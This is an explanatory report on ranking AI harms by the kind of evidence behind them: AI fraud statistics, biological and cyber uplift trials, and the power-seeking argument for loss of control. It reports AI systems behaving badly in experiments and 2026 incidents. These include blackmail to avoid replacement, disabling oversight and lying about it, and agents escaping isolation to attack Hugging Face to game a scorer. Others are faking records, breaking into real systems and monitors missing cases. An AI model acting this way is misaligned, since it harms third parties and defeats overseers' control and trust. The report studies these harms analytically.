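# Comparing and prioritising AI harms that rest on very different kinds of evidence

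## The problem of ranking harms that are known in different ways

Ranking AI harms means deciding which ones should get money, staff, research and regulation first. Governments do it when they draft a law, AI companies when they choose what to test before a release, and charitable funders when they pick between grant applications. This is like comparing other public risks, but the evidence varies more. For some AI harms the evidence is complaints from victims, for others it is rising test scores, and for a few it is mainly an argument, along with laboratory results consistent with it.

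### Three harms

AI-enabled fraud has thousands of known victims, but its total size is still an estimate. Criminals clone a relative's voice, or fake a video of an executive, and persuade the victim to transfer money. The FBI first counted such cases in its Internet Crime Report for 2025, which recorded 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That was about 4% of all reported losses that year, which HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts at almost $21 billion. The bureau warned that its AI count could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The Consumer Federation of America estimates AI-related losses at $6.3 billion, in a piece reposted in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to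 Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both this estimate and the federation's total for all online crime are about seven times the reported figures, so the AI estimate looks like the FBI's figure scaled up for under-reporting, and is probably not a separate measurement.

AI could also help people to build weapons or carry out very large cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their cyber operations, but could not determine whether AI had made attacks worse overall. The CyberGym benchmark tests whether an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) can reproduce known flaws in real software. The best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel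 on AI* (2026). A prediction that AI will help someone shut down a country's hospitals would be a projection from results like these. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons. The United Nations panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about how large that danger is.

Loss of control is the hardest of these harms to document. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase for hypothesised scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, systems must be capable of undermining oversight, tend to use that capability, and be deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. Experiments provide some evidence on the first two conditions. In one, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at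 all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. Experts still disagree widely. Some find it plausible that loss of control could lead to human extinction, while others think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

Saying that one of these harms deserves more effort than another might mean that it does more damage this year, that it could do more damage if it happened, that people are surer of it, or that an extra million dollars would prevent more of it. A fraud investigator and a biosecurity official could each call their own problem the most urgent and both be right, because they mean different things. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how the public discusses extreme risks, asks why people should not care about both the short-term and the long-term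 risks of AI, and then concedes that there are "issues of resource allocation, of course". Concern for one harm need not reduce concern for another, but harms have to be ranked because time and money are limited. An evaluator who spends a month on voice clones, for example, cannot spend that month on pathogens.

Listing more harms does not help much with ranking them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,612 risks from 65 existing classifications. It labels each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, whether it arises before or after deployment, and which of 24 subdomains it belongs to. No label records how anyone knows about the risk. Fraud and manipulation appear in 40% of the source documents, cyberattacks and weapons in 57%, and AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones in 48%. These percentages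 reflect what the writers of classifications thought worth listing, so they should not be read as priorities. Slattery and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to set priorities add other information, such as expert ratings.

### Kinds of evidence and other basic terms

An *observed harm* is an AI harm with documented instances. An *extrapolated harm* is one that people project from a measured trend, a test result or a smaller instance of the same thing. A *theory-based harm* is one that people expect because an argument or model implies it, although there is no instance of it or trend leading to it.

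These labels apply to a harm of a stated size. Cyberattacks as a category have no single label, because AI-assisted intrusions are observed, while an AI-enabled attack that cripples a power grid is extrapolated. The line between extrapolation and theory can also be disputed. People who regard a model disabling a simulated monitor as a small case of losing control will say that loss of control is already an extrapolated harm, while those who attribute the result to the researchers' instructions will say that the case for it still rests almost entirely on argument. Loss of control counts as theory-based here, with growing experimental support, because no measured trend yet extends to a system that people cannot bring back under control.

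*Likelihood* is the chance that a harm occurs within some period, and *severity* is how bad it would be. *Risk* combines the two. Companies often combine them in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. *Uncertainty* is lack of knowledge about either quantity, and people often confuse it with low likelihood. A lottery win is very unlikely, but its odds are known almost exactly. The odds of losing control of AI are disputed, and that is no reason to treat them as small.

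A *base rate* is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Complaint files provide something like a base rate for fraud. Loss of control has no agreed set of comparable cases, so any probability given for it is someone's credence. Both are written as percentages, so a reader who sees them in the same matrix cannot tell which one is based on many past cases.

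Two terms describe only the size of a harm. *Catastrophic harm* is harm on the scale of a large disaster or worse, though the threshold differs between sources. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Marginal risk* is the risk that AI adds to what existing technology makes possible. The FBI's $893 million figure does not measure marginal risk, because some of those victims would have lost money to a scammer using an ordinary telephone.

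### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

People debating AI harms often divide them into near-term and long-term. They usually assume that near-term harms are well documented and modest, and that long-term harms are speculative and enormous. This combines three separate questions: when a harm would occur, how large it would be, and what kind of evidence there is for it.

The kind of evidence for a harm is a poor guide to how soon it could happen or how large it could be. Companies now deploy many AI agents, often several built on the same model, and such agents may all fail in the same way at the same time. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence of this in deployed systems. Such failures could happen soon, but the case for expecting them is mostly theoretical. Harms that have already been observed can be very large. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries,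 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. If that share held across the adult population of those countries, there would probably be millions of victims.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, made the most careful attempt to take the distinction apart. They found four dimensions in it:

- capabilities, or whether the concern is with current AI systems or much more advanced ones;
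- impacts, or whether the effects on society are immediate or far in the future;
- certainty, or how well people understand the issue;
- extremity, or how large the effects might be.

Certainty, extremity, when a system exists and when its effects occur are all matters of degree. Certainty corresponds roughly to the kind of evidence for a harm, and extremity to the harm's size. The two timings are separate because today's systems can have distant effects. For example, injustice from current algorithms can turn into lasting and perhaps irreversible inequality. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) argues that "near term" is inaccurate for bias and discrimination, which will be around for the foreseeable future, and that the phrase can belittle people who put those problems first. According to *Bridging the Gap* (2021), present problems are likely to influence how vulnerable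 society is to later dangers, and effects such as surveillance and job automation may grow as AI capabilities do.

The blurring has led people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by using survey data to argue that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was more about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem at that time, which a survey about dates could not settle.

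### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* and a UN panel both use the term *evidence dilemma* for the difficulty of deciding while the evidence is uneven. The report grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England and draws on more than 100 experts. The UN panel has 40 members and published its first assessment in July 2026.

Bengio and colleagues write that AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The United Nations panel's summary puts more emphasis on the risk that the evidence decision-makers need will arrive too late to use. The panel's chapter on governance covers both risks, citing the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio chairs that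 report and co-chairs the panel, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. In a United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio also said that science currently cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities increase, but this does not establish how probable such harm is.

The dilemma is much milder for some harms than for others. With fraud, a government can try a rule, look at next year's complaints and change the rule. More people are defrauded in the meantime, but the government learns from the wait. With loss of control, or a pandemic started with AI's help, the first conclusive case might be the disaster that the rule was supposed to prevent. The United Nations panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", after listing ways to learn sooner: harder tests in realistic working environments, methods for inspecting what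 happens inside a model, and monitoring after release.

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence base for the risks in their report as "uneven". They count harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities among those with robust empirical evidence, while the evidence for risks from future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Even for fraud, they note that systematic data on prevalence and severity are lacking. They also warn that including a risk does not necessarily imply that it is likely or severe, or that it requires policy action. The report's contents page therefore can't be read as a ranking either, especially as the 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy and some other subjects that the 2025 edition covered.

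### Ranking harms and ranking measures

Suppose one harm causes society 1,000 units of harm a year, and the best available programme would remove 1% of it. Another causes 200 units a year, and a programme with the same budget would remove 20%. The first harm is five times as large, but the second programme would prevent 40 units of harm, compared with 10 for the first. Ranking the harms by size therefore gives the opposite order from ranking the programmes by how much harm they would prevent, and a funder should use the second ranking to decide where the next dollar goes.

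This difference explains some apparent disputes about how large a harm is. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, once compared concern about advanced AI to concern about overpopulation on Mars, and asked how anyone could "productively worry" about it yet. Prunkl and Whittlestone read this as doubt that work on the danger would achieve anything, which is compatible with the danger being very large. It can also be read as a claim that the danger is small.

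Evidence that a harm exists can be stronger or weaker than evidence that measures against it work. AI-generated video is well documented, yet in one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that participants correctly identified only from 10.7% to 21.6%. The FBI's Operation Level Up, which finds and warns people who are being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment scams, looks more useful. HSToday reports that it has notified more than 8,000 victims and avoided over $500 million in losses since 2024. Such a warning can help whether or not the scammer used AI. Biological misuse is an extrapolated harm, but experiments already support one partial remedy. They show that developers can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats by filtering its training data. In general, though, little is known about what works. The United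 Nations panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found thin evidence of their effectiveness in practice.

### The steps of a ranking

A complete procedure has to get from scattered evidence to a division of effort. The steps, in order, are these.

1. State each harm at a definite size and over a definite period, then establish what the incident records, trends, tests and arguments can each show about it.
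2. Turn that evidence into a probability or a range of probabilities, and keep a note of how much rests on base rates and how much on credence.
3. Put the severities on one scale, so that stolen savings, a humiliating fake image and a death become comparable. Expert panels can supply such judgements, for instance by the Delphi method, in which they answer successive rounds of questionnaires.
4. Choose a rule for combining the results. One rule ranks by *expected harm*, the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability and then summed. The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before anyone has established its probability. *Shrinkage* moves an estimate towards a prior expectation, and further the noisier the estimate is. A decision-maker may also set an *evidential standard*, the amount and kind of evidence to demand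 before taking a given measure.
5. Check whether the comparison itself does damage, as critics allege when they say that attention to catastrophic risk takes attention or resources from present harms.
6. Compare the measures that are actually available and divide the effort among them, including in the common case where the people who must decide do not accept the same ranking.

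## What incident records, trends and theoretical arguments can each establish

One documented case proves that a harm can happen, but most records of AI incidents cannot establish how often it happens. Trends and tests can provide evidence beyond the recorded cases, but only while what they measure stays connected to the harm. Theoretical arguments can extend furthest beyond those cases, but they depend on premises that nobody may be able to check until late.

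### Incident records

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI. People submit reports, usually press articles, and editors group them into numbered incidents. The numbering had reached 1,697 by late September 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find incidents in the news.

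Readers of an incident record conclude that AI can cause a kind of harm because a source described the harm and somebody connected it to an AI system. In August 2026, for example, Australia's public broadcaster reported that an AI tool for transcribing medical appointments had put a false claim of illegal drug use into a patient's record. Hospitals now know that this can happen. They can't tell from the incident database whether the base rate is one appointment in a thousand or one in a million, because the database doesn't count the appointments that went well.

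The numerator is also a problem, because it depends on what journalists report and what volunteers submit. In September 2026, the database's front page listed five incidents, including the arrest of a Kansas police lieutenant in 2022 and a knife attack in Zurich in 2024. Plotting incidents by date of entry would put both in the wrong year. Two of the five involved police officers who used licence-plate readers to track women. Somebody had probably gone looking for such cases, which is useful but doesn't show that they had become more common that month.

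Some harms never appear in incident records. A job applicant rejected by a screening program, for example, will rarely learn why, and so may not know there is anything to report. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate every incident in the database on five levels of severity across 13 kinds of harm. It warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample, and that rating incidents one at a time misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. A ranking by number of incidents would therefore favour harms that are sudden, visible and easy to blame on AI.

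Companies also know of many more failures than the public does. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents involving agents at AI companies, more than ten times the highest number in the public database. Most had no known harm in the outside world. Much of the gap presumably comes from a lower threshold for calling something an incident, which is another reason not to compare counts from different collections.

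A rising count of incidents can mean more harm or more attention. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that tracks reported cyberattacks in which attackers used AI, lists 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Its compilers say the counts show "what got noticed and written up". They also grade the evidence, and treat AI use as confirmed in 146 of the 289 cases. Only 57 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers.

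The mix of cases is a little more informative than the total. AI carried out part or all of the attack with some autonomy in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026. More reporting would not change the mix by itself unless reporters favoured some kinds of case over others. They do, because an attack that an AI agent ran on its own is more newsworthy than one in which a chatbot edited a phishing email. But the shift is too large for news value alone to explain, especially as security firms and model providers publish many of the reports.

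### Trends and tests

People often extrapolate from the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would need. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain tasks that agents could complete doubled every four to seven months.

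Projections based on doubling times of four and seven months soon diverge. Starting from half-hour tasks, doubling every seven months gives tasks of about five and a half hours after two years, while doubling every four months gives 32-hour tasks. The choice of tasks also matters. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in June that agents could already complete some tasks that would take humans weeks. Those tasks involved recreating existing programs without seeing their source code. An agent can check such work by comparing its copy's behaviour with the original's, which few jobs allow.

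None of these figures measures harm. To get from a test score to an actual harm, several further things have to be true, and each needs its own evidence. For biological weapons they are roughly these:

1. The model answers difficult questions about biology correctly.
2. A novice plans better with the model than with an ordinary internet search. This is where marginal risk comes in.
3. The novice can carry out the physical work, including every stage that depends on practice.
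4. Somebody with the intent and the resources tries it, and neither the model's safeguards nor anyone else stops them.
5. The attack causes harm on the scale that the forecast describes.

Models now do very well on written biology tests, so most of the argument is about whether they help people plan and carry out attacks. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested the planning step. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4, people with the model wrote attack plans that scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by people who had only the internet. That is a large difference, but the trial did not measure whether anyone could carry out the plans.

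Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet while attempting laboratory tasks between June and August 2025. Together, the tasks stood in for a more dangerous procedure. The team registered its plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

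This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the percentages represent only about four people in one group and five in the other, and a trial can detect only a very large effect when almost everyone fails. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and on the task with the biggest gap 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced a novice's chances of success or more than doubled them. The trial suggests that models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but may have helped them somewhat.

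Models have improved a great deal since then, and while they keep improving, a negative result goes out of date sooner than a positive one. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the statement, which gives no numbers. The statement is some evidence that people attempt this misuse, and Anthropic is unusually well placed to see such attempts, but without numbers nobody can compare its results with the published trial.

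Extrapolation from AI capabilities went publicly wrong in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top global risk for the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war. Billions of people were about to vote, and AI had made convincing fakes cheap to produce. Fakes did appear, including a clone of President Biden's voice that told voters in New Hampshire not to take part in a primary. But *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), a series by Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, found only 27 viral cases across the British, French and European Parliament elections, and no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably altered the result of the US election.

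The forecast was too high because the cost of making a fake, although it had fallen, had never been the main obstacle. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), found no deceptive intent in half of their cases, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. A fake also has to reach people who do not already agree with it and then change what they do. Bengio and colleagues note that AI-generated content can match human-written content in experiments on influence, but experimenters can make sure that their subjects read the message.

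The correction applies to one specific harm, AI fakes deciding the major elections of 2024, which proved smaller than feared. Even there, finding "no measurable effect" does not establish that the effect was zero, because nobody can rerun an election without the fakes. Results from 2024 also do not settle what later tools can do. The United Nations panel is also worried about a gradual erosion of the shared facts on which democratic debate depends, which an election result would not reveal.

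### The argument that capable systems would seek power

Evidence for or against a theory-based harm is evidence about the premises of the argument that predicts it. The best-known such argument about AI holds that capable systems with goals would try to gain power, including power over the people who are supposed to control them. Stephen Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is the most careful full statement. A simplified version of the argument needs five premises.

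*People will build AI systems that are highly capable, plan towards goals, and understand their own situation.* Such a system could foresee how people would react to what it does. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler objected that companies could get the same benefits from many narrow services, none of which pursues a long-term aim. The objection was good, but it is weaker now that companies sell agents as products. However, an agent that works on a task for a day still has a much shorter planning horizon than the argument concerns.

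*Some of these systems will have goals that their developers did not intend.* Training rewards behaviour, and two systems can behave identically in training while pursuing different goals that lead them to act differently later. *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) replies that the number of possible bad goals is irrelevant, because countless bizarre rules would fit any neural network's training data, yet networks mostly learn sensible ones. This shows that counting possible bad goals is not enough to show that systems will have them. It leaves open whether training rewards something undesirable, such as getting a passing score by any means.

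*Power is useful for almost any goal.* Suppose a machine can either be switched off, which is a single outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its preferences among the four are random, there is a three in four chance that its favourite requires staying on, whatever the outcomes are. Alex Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a wide class of decision problems, most possible goals make it best to keep options open, and being switched off closes nearly all of them.

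The argument's weak point is its assumption of random goals, since developers do not choose goals at random. Trained systems also do not follow perfectly optimal plans. J. Dmitri Gallow found a second difficulty in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Even with random desires, Gallow's analysis supports a bias towards keeping later choices open and preserving present desires, but no general bias towards acquiring resources or self-improvement. Seizing power may also be a slow and risky way for a system to achieve a modest goal with a short deadline.

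*People will fail to notice and correct the problem in time.* Engineers usually learn from small failures before large ones, and there is no obvious reason why AI developers would not do the same. The usual reply is that a system that can recognise a test may behave well during the test and badly afterwards. The United Nations panel reports that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results in them. Developers could then correct the failures they see and miss the hidden ones.

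*The outcome will be a permanent loss of human control over something that matters on a global scale.* This premise has the least evidence on either side. The main objection is that outwitting people is different from overpowering them. An AI system needs computers, electricity, money and people's cooperation, and governments, companies and other AI systems can contest its access to all of these. Defenders answer that people would hand over most of them to a useful system.

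If all five premises are true, the conclusion follows. The argument is useful even to someone who doubts several of them, because it identifies a mechanism, so researchers know which behaviour to test for. It is little help in predicting dates, and people can get a probability from it only if they already have one for each premise. It is also hard to refute, because believers and sceptics both expect a weak model to behave well. And it is too easy to confirm if "seeking power" is defined so broadly that it includes an agent looking for a password or a person applying for a promotion.

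### Loss of control, from argument to incidents

For a long time, there was almost nothing to go on but theoretical argument. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about giving purposes to machines that people could not easily interrupt, but no machine then could be used to test the warning. By 2025 researchers could run experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a team at Anthropic and elsewhere gave models control of a fictional company's email and let them discover that they were about to be replaced, along with embarrassing information about the executive responsible. In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs.

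In 2026 Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported four more failures in simulations, in which models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes, and coached whistleblowers. These experiments show that models can do these things and will do them under some conditions. They don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to bring the behaviour out. A sceptic could still argue that the models were playing a role in an obvious fiction.

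That reply became harder to defend in July 2026, when agents in a cybersecurity test attacked a real company. OpenAI had been running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit software flaws. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, sent three people to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

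Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the benchmark's makers had included some flaws that nobody can exploit. The agents looked for a way to fool the automated scorer and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Of 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90% quickly joined in. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' own actions, all on a small scale as far as the investigators could see. When agents gave a reason for wanting to fake records, it was to deceive the scorer, and the investigators saw no cases where it was to deceive people.

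The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. The scope excluded whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Projecting from this incident to a larger one requires answers to those questions.

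Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 evaluation runs and, on July 30, disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. A fourth, from January, came to light in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, covers all four but examines the January one only briefly. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

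Early incident reports are often wrong about causes. Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated, but it withdrew that explanation within two months. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have made strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote.

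Restarting a transcript many times also gives a rough estimate of how often a model behaves as it did in the original episode. One unreleased research model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that the target was real, but when researchers reran the episode, it kept attacking in most of the runs.

The 2026 incidents can be set against several denominators, which give very different impressions of how common such behaviour is. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had separately tested Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of those 43 runs. In a simulated exercise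 that Anthropic built so that the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

These figures are compatible because the model had no reason to break into anything in most of the 481 million transcripts, whereas it had little to do in the simulated exercise except break in. Ranking this harm requires the rate of break-ins in the situations where people will actually use such models, weighted by how often those situations arise, and nobody has measured that.

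An empty incident record can mislead in the opposite direction. In February 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* based some of its confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 on weeks of public use without a major incident. An early version of that model had broken into third-party systems during a test in January, but Anthropic did not find out until August. This does not contradict METR's claim, which was about public use, but it shows that no incidents were known partly because nobody had yet searched in the right place.

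### What the incidents confirm, and what they leave to argument

The incidents support some of the premises much better than others. Agents pursued a passing score, a goal their developers had not intended, and sought credentials, access and control over records because these helped them achieve it. This is the pattern Omohundro described, on a small scale and in the real world. Researchers had not staged a threat to shut the models down, so the most common objection to the laboratory work does not apply.

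There is also evidence that people may miss the problem. Anthropic says that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. A new monitor it tried, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. But Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, catch such behaviour reliably. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments.

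The incidents offer little evidence for the larger claims. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. The OpenAI agents did coordinate and tamper with records, but in pursuit of a benchmark score. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, but Wijk and colleagues note from OpenAI's account that agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after that date. This limited loss of control over some agents now counts as an observed harm. Irreversible loss of control remains a theory-based harm, because it would still require longer-term goals, much greater capability and the failure of every attempt at correction.

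The case for safety depends on argument too. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger of misalignment in high-stakes settings through a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. It lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks and that their behaviour could change suddenly with scale. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

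In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assess that reasoning. They agree on balance that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because those models were not capable enough. They give much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training, consider the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubt that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it asked for no redactions.

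The two organisations agreed on the rating but disagreed about why it was right, and the reason matters more than the rating when ranking harms. Good safeguards might also protect against the next model, but a lack of capability protects only until the next model has that capability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, describes a similar partial disagreement, about AI systems that speed up AI research. METR had much more access this time and again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

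Better measurement would help, but Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra calls the science of loss of control "nascent", to put it generously. A good score on a company's alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. Cotra also thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

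## Turning uneven evidence into probabilities

Anthropic and METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but "low" could mean one chance in fifty or one in a million. Comparing such a risk with fraud or ransomware requires estimating its probability. The usual methods are counting past cases, modelling a scenario step by step, and asking experts. Even figures that look like simple counts usually involve some judgement.

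### Counting past cases

Counting past cases works well when there are many of them and the future resembles the past. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5, nine of 43 runs were bad, a rate of 21%. With so few runs, the rate depends partly on luck, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 11% to 35%.

That interval accounts for random variation between similar runs, but not for uncertainty about whether the runs resemble anything customers do, which another thousand runs would not reduce. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) separate these two kinds of uncertainty and argue that frequencies can express only the first. Researchers often don't report even the first kind. In the studies of bias in hiring software that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 75% of results had no estimate of variability.

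Estimates of financial losses can be imprecise even though these losses look easier to count. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses from online crime in 2024, from 859,532 complaints. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats that figure as a lower bound and starts instead from an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate draws on a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, both scaled up, and on security spending. It includes the cost of defence, so it is not simply a corrected version of the FBI figure. Since the range is tenfold even for a harm with hundreds of thousands of complaints a year, estimates for rarer harms are unlikely to be precise.

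For a harm that has never happened, counting past cases puts only a loose upper limit on its probability. Ten years without a disaster are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an annual probability as high as 26%. Even that limit assumes the risk is constant, which is hard to believe of a technology that changes every few months.

### Multiplying the steps of a scenario

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have few disasters to count, so they break an accident into steps and estimate each one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does the same for nine kinds of cyberattack. In the scenario it explains most fully, a gang of about ten criminals breaks into a small or medium-sized company, copies its data, encrypts its computers and demands a ransom. The paper first estimates the losses without AI.

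| Input | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |
| Ransom, averaged over victims who pay and victims who refuse | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |

An attempt succeeds only if the gang completes every step. The researchers put the chance of breaking in at 60%, of running malicious code at 50% and of gaining administrator rights at 70%, each figure assuming that the previous step worked. Six more steps, from mapping the network to encrypting the files, have chances between 65% and 90%. Multiplying all nine figures gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. At that rate, ten gangs making 200 attempts each per year, with damage of about $0.8 million per success, cause annual losses of about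 $102 million.

Many of the inputs are partly guesses. The 200 attempts, for instance, are a compromise between three figures: 150, based on how much work ten people can do; 350, based on records of successful attacks; and 400, based on how often a gang would need a payout to stay motivated. The 350 assumes about 10% of attempts succeed. With the model's own success rate of 6.4%, it would have been nearly 550.

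To estimate AI's effect, the researchers asked how each factor would change if criminals had unrestricted use of a model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine human specialists answered for the ransomware scenario in two rounds, using a version of the Delphi method. A language model playing five different experts answered for all nine scenarios. A computer then drew a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many thousands of times. With the simulated experts' ranges and AI as capable as the best models of late 2025, 90% of the results fell between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, a roughly 200-fold spread.

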